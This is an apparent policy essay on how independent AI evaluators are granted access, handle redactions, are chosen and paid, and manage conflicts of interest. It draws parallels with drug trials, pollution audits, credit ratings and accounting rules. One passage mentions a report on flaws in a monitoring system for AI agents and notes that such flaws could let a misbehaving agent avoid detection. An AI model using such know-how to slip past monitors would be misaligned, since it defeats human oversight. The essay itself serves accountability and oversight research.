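When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on October 15, it argued that some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. Evaluators would therefore see this information on the public's behalf and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally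 privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it finds them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

These terms are better for readers than those for METR's two reports of November 5, from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR presumably agreed to those terms earlier, since the work behind the reports began in August.

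### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its November assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and whether the company's models were improving faster as a result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR kept the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

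METR described its access as unprecedented. This access included measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up, and forecasts for a future model, according to the passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get access to them, so its assessment is based on records and interviews.

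Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Readers can examine only some of the reasons for this conclusion.

| Question | What readers can examine | What Anthropic kept private |
|---|---|---|
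| How much faster are the models improving? | A combined benchmark score that rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the increase is due to AI? | METR's estimate of roughly 80%, and some of its reasoning | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations |
| Could anything slow it down? | METR's general conclusions | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

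A reader with only the public evidence could reasonably believe in a small acceleration or a very large one. The figure of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been understated, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

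METR based its figure of about two partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from speeding up rival developers. METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, but that its table and notes covered every redaction important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

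Mowshowitz reads this as a hint that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to make. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might interpret the evidence differently, but they can't examine it while it is redacted.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had explained why this matters in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other companies can learn from it, scientists with less to gain from faster development than company employees can join the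 debate, and everyone can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra accepted that intellectual property would make perfect transparency impossible, but thought METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack came fairly close, because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as Cotra could. By METR's own account, the November assessment did not reach that level of transparency.

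Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them. McCandlish argued that the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research. This is partly a safety argument, since someone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly has good reason not to want Anthropic's methods for speeding it up published. But the same argument would justify hiding almost any evidence in a report about acceleration, including evidence that the company's public statements were too reassuring.

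METR caught one such statement in Anthropic's public risk report in August, where Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nothing in the public version was false, and an outsider could not have found the problem without seeing the private one.

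Anthropic let METR publish this at an awkward time. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that Amodei had called for slower progress while METR was at work, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public, though investors may not have minded hearing that its models were improving faster. Anthropic had also planned to let METR check how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, but dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. This kept the answer from the public at least as effectively as a redaction would have, because METR never learned it. METR disclosed that the check had been dropped.

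### Publication rights in drug trials

Medical journals have tried to stop sponsors from controlling what researchers publish. In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members edit leading journals, announced that they would not publish a study if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. The committee now recommends that authors avoid agreements that limit their access to the study's data, or their freedom to analyse it and to publish when and where they choose. It also recommends that authors describe the sponsor's role in the study and in the decision to publish it.

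Two groups of researchers have compared what trial protocols allowed with what the published articles disclosed. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined Danish protocols from the mid-1990s. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) used protocols that six ethics committees approved between 2000 and 2003.

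| | Gøtzsche and colleagues | Kasenda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols examined | 44 | 647, of which 456 mentioned a publication agreement |
| Protocols that constrained publication | 40 of 44 (91%) | 393 of 456 (86%) |
| What counted as a constraint | Any limit on publication rights; in 22 protocols (50%) the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both | A right to disapprove the manuscript, or at least to review it |
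| Disclosure in the published articles | No article mentioned the constraints | 71 of 268 articles (26%) mentioned the agreement, and 52 of the 71 matched the protocol |

The 86% figure combines powers from opposite ends of the ranking above, because a right to review a manuscript may amount to no more than notice and comment. The Danish figure of 50% better indicates how often sponsors had strong control, but it comes from a small sample in one country. Neither study shows how often sponsors used their powers. Gøtzsche and colleagues found similar constraints in 44 more protocols from 2004, three years after the editors' announcement, so the announcement had evidently not changed the contracts much by then.

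Sponsors have sometimes used these powers to block publication. Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, found that a best-selling thyroid drug worked no better than cheaper versions. Dong's contract required the manufacturer's written consent to publish. Dong withdrew the article under threat of legal action shortly before it was due to appear in *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, in January 1995. It was not published until 1997.

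AI evaluators already disclose publication terms better than most of these trial reports did. METR prints them at the top, while none of the Danish articles mentioned them. Journal editors can in principle insist on acceptable terms because drug companies want their trials in respected journals. AI evaluation has no equivalent check, since an evaluator can publish on its own website under any terms it likes. Customers and regulators could apply similar pressure by refusing to rely on a report that the developer had a right to block.

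### Terms that would help readers

A short list of redaction grounds does the most to protect the findings. If Quillon had been limited to the kinds of grounds Anthropic has named for METR, it could not have justified cutting the paragraph about the struck-out tasks, which contains no customer data, legal advice or model architecture. It is less clear whether the list would have changed METR's November assessment. Some estimates of algorithmic progress might reveal a model's architecture, but a general account of bottlenecks would not have to. The full list would not be narrow if it included anything that might help a competitor.

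A contract could also require the developer to offer vaguer wording before it deletes anything. Anthropic might not want to publish an exact measure of its training efficiency, but it might let METR write that the measure had risen by between 50% and 150%. Readers would know the direction and rough strength of the evidence. This would not always work, because sometimes the existence of a technique is the secret. The neutral panel that settles disputes over access could also settle disputes over redactions, since a developer that interprets its own list can read any category on it too broadly.

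Deadlines matter most for reports that could affect a launch. Quillon might get ten business days to comment and request redactions before Fenwick could publish. The period should start when Fenwick delivers its draft, whatever the launch date, and an extension should need a stated reason, such as an unrepaired security flaw. Security researchers commonly give software companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. On October 22, 2026, METR published a report about weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, describing the system as it was up to July 21. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had patched the flaws that affected its working systems before the report came out, though METR had not verified this. Publishing the flaws in July could have shown an attacker, or a misbehaving agent, how to avoid detection.

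An evaluator can comment on redactions with little effort, and METR has done so several times. After METR's GPT-5 evaluation, METR's Lucas Sato said the cuts were details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about the interim report, and that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. In October 2025 METR (2025) compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report and found the redactions "justified on balance". In November 2026 METR reported that the redactions had removed most of its best evidence. These statements help readers judge how much they are taking on trust, and each is more credible because METR has been willing to reach different conclusions.

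Such a statement can still miss evidence that nobody redacted because it never got into the draft. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, there were no specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A fuller statement would cover omitted evidence and cancelled checks as well as redactions. It would also depend on the evaluator being willing to criticise the company. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a reason to want a second reader who doesn't depend on companies for access.

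A regulator with an unredacted copy could be that reader. Transluce will give its unredacted report to a committee of OpenAI's board. This is better than nothing, but the committee belongs to the company being assessed. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic's commercial objection is much weaker for a regulator bound to secrecy, because sharing the report with one wouldn't speed up a competitor.

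Drug regulation shows how a complete record of trials can reveal selective publication. American drug companies must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results if they want approval for a drug. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the medical literature. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and researchers published 37 of them. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made the results look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 positive.

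The FDA had held some of those files for about two decades before Turner and colleagues made the comparison, while doctors prescribed the drugs. Giving a regulator an unredacted copy therefore helps the public only if the regulator can act on it or correct a misleading report. The contract could also set a date for releasing the redacted passages, perhaps two years later. By then, rivals would probably have little use for most of the evidence missing from METR's report, and outside researchers could check whether METR had interpreted it correctly.

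## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Quillon could accept all of these publication terms and still avoid harsh reports by hiring someone other than Fenwick next time. Under the developer-pays model, the company that needs an evaluation chooses the evaluator and pays the fee. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically still do both under the leading US proposals for licensed evaluators.

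### How the developer-pays model works

Quillon first compares Fenwick with two rivals. It can ask all three about their prices and security, and read their past reports to see who tends to be strict. It then agrees to pay Fenwick $300,000 whatever the result, so Fenwick has no immediate reason to be lenient.

The reason is the prospect of later contracts. Leading developers release a model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a regular client is worth far more than a single job. After an unfavorable report, Quillon can give the next job to someone else. Quillon doesn't have to threaten this, because Fenwick can foresee it.

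Suppose Fenwick makes a profit of $60,000 on each contract. After a favourable report there is a 90% chance that Quillon hires it again, and after an unfavourable one the chance is 50%. If all its reports are favourable, Fenwick can expect ten contracts in a row, worth

$60,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $600,000.

One unfavourable report lowers its chance of keeping this work by 40 percentage points, which costs it an average of

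(0.9 − 0.5) × $600,000 = $240,000.

That is four times its profit from the job. Banning payment that depends on the findings would not remove this incentive, because the fee for each job is fixed.

A reputation for strictness could make up some of the loss. Quillon gains little from a favourable report by an evaluator known to be lenient, so it has some reason to hire a respected one. But this works only if readers can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones. They get few chances to find out, since a dangerous model may go years without causing a disaster that exposes a bad report.

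### Being paid and being chosen

Quillon's choice of evaluator can mislead readers even if the fee doesn't influence the evaluator's findings. Suppose five honest evaluators have tests that catch 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of dangerous models, and each raises a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. As before, 20% of new models are dangerous. If the evaluator were assigned at random, a favourable report would lower the chance that Quillon's model is dangerous to 5%. If Quillon always picked the evaluator with the weakest test, a favourable report would lower it only to about 10%.

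A company can also pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wants an outside review of a financial firm, either the FCA or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. When the FCA appoints the reviewer, the reviewer can't expect the firm to reward leniency with more work.

| | The company pays a fee | The company pays no fee |
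|---|---|---|
| The company chooses | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic, Transluce at OpenAI |
| Someone else chooses | A reviewer whom the FCA appoints | The European Commission using its legal powers |

Evaluators who take no fee may still receive payment in kind. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, but only for the pilot. Free model credits that an evaluator can spend on anything are closer to a grant. METR states that it uses access and tokens provided by AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the units in which developers measure and charge for model use, and they can be worth a lot. For example, the AI agents in the Hugging Face investigation cost more than Fenwick's whole evaluation.

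If a developer withdrew its credits, the evaluator would have to find the money elsewhere or stop some of its other research. Evaluators could limit this dependence by buying their own credits for general research and accepting free ones only for tests of that developer's models. They could also publish the market value of whatever they accept, so readers could compare it with a fee.

### The Gujarat experiment

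The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there that might pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new audit rules for two years. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

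The new rules had four parts:

- *Assignment.* The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- *Payment.* A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- *Re-checks.* Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- *Accuracy pay.* In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

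Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates such as soot and dust, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

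Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new rules was subject to all four. Random assignment might have achieved little without the re-checks, since an auditor who had no need to please the plant could still have saved time by inventing the numbers. Accuracy pay began a year after the other parts, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect, because by the second year auditors had also learned that the engineers did return to re-check their work.

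The re-checks would be easiest to copy in AI evaluations that produce measurements. A second evaluator could re-run a random fifth of Fenwick's 400 tasks, and Fenwick could earn a bonus if the results agreed. Nobody can re-measure a judgement that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe. The gains would probably also be smaller than in Gujarat, where many auditors were reporting false readings. Critics usually say that AI evaluators are too dependent, not that they make up results. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant for a bad reading, so plants had a reason to pollute less once the readings were true.

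### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Kalkar and colleagues give the usual account, in which a bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another, and investors relied on the grades until the housing market collapsed. An agency typically earned its full fee only if the bank used its grade, so in practice its pay depended on the grade it gave.

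Economists still disagree about how much of this failure was due to who paid the rating agencies. The agencies said in their defence that they, like most of the market, had not expected house prices to fall nationwide. That mistake would have led to bad ratings no matter who paid for them.

There is good evidence that who paid the evaluator made some difference in an earlier and simpler market, bond ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging bond issuers, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. S&P's ratings were lower on average than Moody's while investors paid for them, and rose to about the same level after S&P began charging issuers.

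Shopping for the most lenient credit rating agency may explain less than the usual account suggests. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied collateralised debt obligations, a complicated kind of security. They found that those rated AAA by two agencies turned out worse than those rated AAA by only one. If banks had mainly shopped for lenient ratings, the reverse should have been true. They concluded that agencies had relaxed their standards to match their competitors. The threat that clients will switch agencies can therefore do harm even if none of them do.

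The AI Evaluator Forum letter recommends that developers embed several evaluators and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ. Adding a second evaluator should help if the two miss different dangers, but it would help less if both were competing for the same developer's next contract.

In June 2008, the three main rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their initial reviews of mortgage securities even if the bank then chose another agency, and to disclose which securities they had reviewed. This addressed both the contingent fee and the hidden shopping, but banks still chose the agency.

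### Arthur Andersen and Enron

In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe an auditor that ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client, and conclude that financial dependence undermines oversight.

Some of Andersen's conduct fits this account. In February 2001, its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's practices. Soon after the partners' discussion, following complaints from Enron, Andersen removed him from work on the company, in effect giving Enron a say in who audited it.

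Other facts make the case less clear. The $52 million was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, although the Houston partners who ran the audit depended on Enron much more. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld important documents. Andersen was convicted for destroying documents, not for the audit, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly.

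Studies of corporate auditors don't settle whether selling other services to clients makes auditors less independent. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their reported earnings. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between fees for these services and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail.

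### What the audit rules restrict

Lawmakers and professional bodies acted anyway. Their rules leave the company paying its auditor but restrict the terms.

| Problem | Rule for financial auditors |
|---|---|
| Pay that depends on the result | US rules and the international code of ethics ban contingent fees for audits. |
| Other business with the client | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans auditors from selling audit clients services such as bookkeeping, valuation and the design of financial systems. EU law caps fees for permitted services at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. |
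| Dependence on one client | Under the international code, an outside accountant must review the work if one listed client provides more than 15% of the firm's fees for two years in a row. After five such years the firm must normally resign. |
| Managers choosing their own auditor | In listed US companies, a committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor. |

AI evaluators could easily adopt the ban on contingent fees. Kalkar and colleagues would also ban extra pay for finding more failures, since that would bias evaluators in the opposite direction.

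The 15% limit would be much harder to meet, because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator funded entirely by their fees would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its income. If Fenwick's annual income is $1.5 million, Quillon's single contract provides 20% of it. The limit would therefore favour large consultancies, which can easily meet it but often sell developers other services or resell the developers' products.

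### Accenture's contract with Anthropic

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on September 18, 2026, the same day that the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes trying to break Anthropic's models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years.

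Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, the fees would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the evaluation contract. By the accountants' measure, it depends far less on one client than Fenwick does.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is more worrying. In *Accenture and Anthropic launch multi-year partnership*, Anthropic (2025) announced that Accenture would set up a business group dedicated to Claude and that about 30,000 of its staff would be trained on the model. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty reported a serious danger in Claude, it would be criticising a product that its parent company helps clients to adopt. The AI Evaluator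 Forum letter calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier developers, and Accenture doesn't meet that condition.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. This gives Accenture another model to sell if Claude does badly, but also an interest in keeping businesses confident about AI in general. The work that creates this conflict also gives Accenture experience of how companies use AI, which is useful in an evaluator. Accenture could reduce the conflict by paying Faculty's evaluators from a separate budget and barring its sales staff from any say in the evaluators' careers, though outsiders would find it hard to check whether that worked.

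Stanciuc reports that Anthropic thinks funding should come from pooled or government sources, but will pay Accenture directly because neither exists yet. Anthropic is candid about this arrangement, but it is better placed than most to change it. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, start a pooled fund with initial money from its members.

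### Evaluators who live on donations

METR depends on donations. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, it has accepted no funding from AI companies, apart from significant free tokens, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, so displeasing Anthropic would not threaten its finances. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

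The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of frontier AI but does not conduct them, also relies on donors. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that the donors included philanthropic organisations, an AI insurance company, and current and former employees of frontier developers.

Other evaluators combine several kinds of income. Apollo Research launched with help from philanthropists, including a grant of about $1.5 million in June 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. It later had a contract with UK AISI to develop tests for deception, and has also tested and advised on developers' systems. An evaluator with several sources of income can more easily survive losing one.

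Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its first embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The possibility of such a sale could matter far more to an evaluator than any fee. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work anyway, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may well make the models safer, but outsiders should give it less weight as an independent check.

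Donations also create conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links among AI companies, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that support supposedly independent evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI.

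Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions. He is right that being a nonprofit doesn't make an evaluator independent. But the links he describes show possible influence, not that any donor has changed a finding. The direction of that influence could also vary, since a donor who owns shares in a developer may prefer a reassuring report and one who fears an AI catastrophe may prefer an alarming one.

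Donors also have less control over a particular evaluation than developers do. They can't remove tasks or refuse access, though they can decline to renew a grant. Evaluators could publish what each large donor gives and apply the accountants' 15% limit to donors as well as clients.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

Four alternatives would stop the developer from choosing its evaluator. In most of them it would still pay, directly or indirectly.

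| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | An independent fund | All developers, by a formula |
| Clearinghouse | A body that assigns evaluators | The developer under evaluation, at a set rate |
| Public evaluator | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through official fees |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium |

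**Pooled levy.** Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes developers pay in advance into a common fund. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan, and a committee would judge their competence before comparing prices. The fund would pay evaluators as they reached milestones, such as delivering an evidence package that others could inspect. It would also hold a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block. This reserve could pay for re-checks like those in Gujarat.

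Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies at 2025 levels. Anthropic has promised Accenture an average of at least $200 million a year, so the contribution might need to be larger, though some of Anthropic's money will go toward building up a new profession.

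If the fund is voluntary, a large contributor can threaten to leave. Even a contribution that can't be withdrawn leaves the contributor some leverage. Meta, for example, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still needs Meta to top up the trust to continue its work. A compulsory levy would remove this threat, but companies could still lobby lawmakers to keep the fund small. They could also try to influence the fund's list of approved methods, which Koivula and Tlaie propose developing with input from industry.

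Bidding also takes time. If choosing an evaluator and testing each took a month, the process would last as long as the average gap between a leading developer's releases. The fund could save time by assigning an evaluator to each developer a year ahead. The evaluator would then have time to learn the developer's systems, but the two sides would also have more time to become friends. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating evaluators after a set period. Rotation would leave less time for friendships to form, but it would also lose expertise, such as the knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure that helped a METR researcher find the flaw in the company's monitoring.

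**Clearinghouse.** A clearinghouse is simpler because it needs no common budget. Quillon would ask it for an evaluator, accept whoever it assigned, and pay a standard fee through it. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar board for credit ratings, which would have assigned an agency to give each new structured security its first rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act required a study instead, and the SEC never created the board. Critics had argued that agencies with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to improve.

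Quillon could still exert control by objecting to evaluators it disliked. Under the fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues, companies could challenge an assignment only over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. A clearinghouse would need a similar limit and should publish the objections.

Expertise is a bigger difficulty. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, but an AI clearinghouse might have few evaluators qualified to run a particular test. Suppose it listed eight evaluators, and only two could test whether a model was hiding its intentions. If it chose at random from all eight, it would have a 75% chance of picking one that couldn't do the job. If it chose only between the two specialists, Quillon could work out who they were and befriend both beforehand.

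**Public evaluators.** Government testers don't need Quillon's next contract. They may also have access to classified information about weapons or cyberattacks that a private evaluator lacks. But ministers can cut their budget or change their priorities, and a government that wants its own country's developers to succeed may not welcome a damaging report. Kalkar and colleagues also mention government salary caps, which make it much harder to compete with AI companies for staff.

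Charging developers for evaluations would protect taxpayers but give the industry another way to influence the evaluator. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help to fund the FDA's reviews of their products. Every five years, before Congress renews the fees, the FDA negotiates targets with the industry, including review deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the analysis. If the analysis was right, drug companies affected the results of reviews by helping to limit the reviewer's time, even though they couldn't choose the reviewer.

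Joint funding by government and industry may reduce the influence of both. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. One committee commissions its research and another reviews it, both independently of the sponsors. This arrangement suits research that takes years, but two rounds of committee review would be too slow for a test that has to finish before a model's launch.

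**Liability insurance.** AI Frontiers proposes legally requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would then assess the risk, and it would have to pay the claims if it hired a lenient evaluator and the model caused harm. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early precedent. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system.

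An AI disaster could be unprecedented and cause more harm than any policy would cover, whereas boiler explosions were common enough for insurers to learn from and each did limited damage. Suppose Quillon has $1 billion of cover and its model could cause $50 billion of harm. An extra month of testing would cost the insurer $2 million and lower the chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The testing would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the insurer only $1 million in expected claims, so the insurer would not pay for it. A higher legal minimum for cover would narrow the gap between the harm prevented and the insurer's savings, if any insurer could afford to offer that much cover.

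Insurers also care only about harm for which someone can sue, which is why Koivula and Tlaie want clear liability laws as well. Quillon would still choose its insurer and could look for one that asked fewer questions. An insurer that underestimates risk should eventually lose money, but if no disaster happens for a long time, it may just look cheaper than its rivals. An insurer would also have little reason to publish its evaluators' findings, since rivals could use them to set their own prices.

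## Personal ties, recusal and cooling-off periods

Rules on who chooses and pays an evaluator apply to organisations, but the people who do the testing can also have conflicts of interest through their shares, spouses, former colleagues and opinions. Even if a clearinghouse assigned Fenwick at random to evaluate Quillon for a fixed fee, Fenwick could still send a researcher who hopes to work at Quillon next year.

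### Ties that can bias a person

| Tie to the developer | Can an outsider measure it? | Can the evaluator get rid of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or share options | Yes, in money | Usually, by selling |
| Family member who works there | The job and any shares, but not the loyalty | No, apart from the shares |
| Past job | Yes, from the dates and duties | Partly, by waiting |
| Hoped-for job | Only once talks have started | Yes, by ending the talks or agreeing to wait |
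| Friendship | Roughly, from facts such as a shared home or office | No, they can only disclose it or step aside |
| Shared beliefs | Poorly, from public writing and memberships | No, they can only disclose them |

Shares are the simplest tie to deal with, although former employees of a private company may have to wait for a buyback or a stock market listing before they can sell. Giving shares away does not always remove the conflict of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves her running their AI company, and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

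The job offer is probably the greater temptation. Imagine that a Fenwick researcher earns $150,000 and owns $10,000 of Quillon shares. If a damaging report cut Quillon's share price by 5%, the researcher would lose $500. If the same report lowered their chance of a $600,000 job at Quillon by ten percentage points, the expected cost would be

0.1 × ($600,000 − $150,000) = $45,000 a year.

A form that asked only about shares would miss the second sum, which is 90 times the first.

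A past job tends to influence an evaluator less as their friends leave the company and it replaces its old systems. However, waiting doesn't remove the conflict when evaluators would be reviewing their own work. Someone who designed Quillon's monitoring system should not assess it while Quillon still uses it, however long ago they left.

### How recusal works

Recusal is the withdrawal of a person or organisation from work in which they have a conflict of interest. It has several steps, and an evaluator can easily leave some out. Suppose the head of Fenwick's testing team lives with a Quillon engineer.

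Before Fenwick picks its team, everyone who might work on the evaluation should declare their ties. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy required its grant investigators to list family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and anyone who supported them financially, where these might overlap with their grants. They had to update the list once a year, which is not often enough for AI evaluators because a leading developer may release six models in that time. Fenwick should ask again at the start of each evaluation, and staff should report any approach about a job when it happens.

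Someone else must then decide whether the tie matters. The head of testing may sincerely think it doesn't, just as the buyers' agents in the valuation experiment thought their role had barely affected their figures. Guidance from UKRI (2023), Britain's main public research funder, allows people other than a line manager, such as a committee chair, to assess declarations. When someone has two roles, another assessor considers the second. At Fenwick, a board member who takes no part in evaluations could decide.

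Recusal can be partial. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations for experts who write treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

If Fenwick removes the head of testing from the evaluation, they should also lose access to the drafts, transcripts and team discussions. Otherwise they could still influence the work through informal comments, or accidentally mention a result at home before Quillon was due to receive it.

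Fenwick then needs a replacement with similar skills. UKRI, which can choose from whole academic disciplines, can avoid some recusals by not inviting assessors with a known conflict, but Fenwick might have to borrow a specialist from another evaluator.

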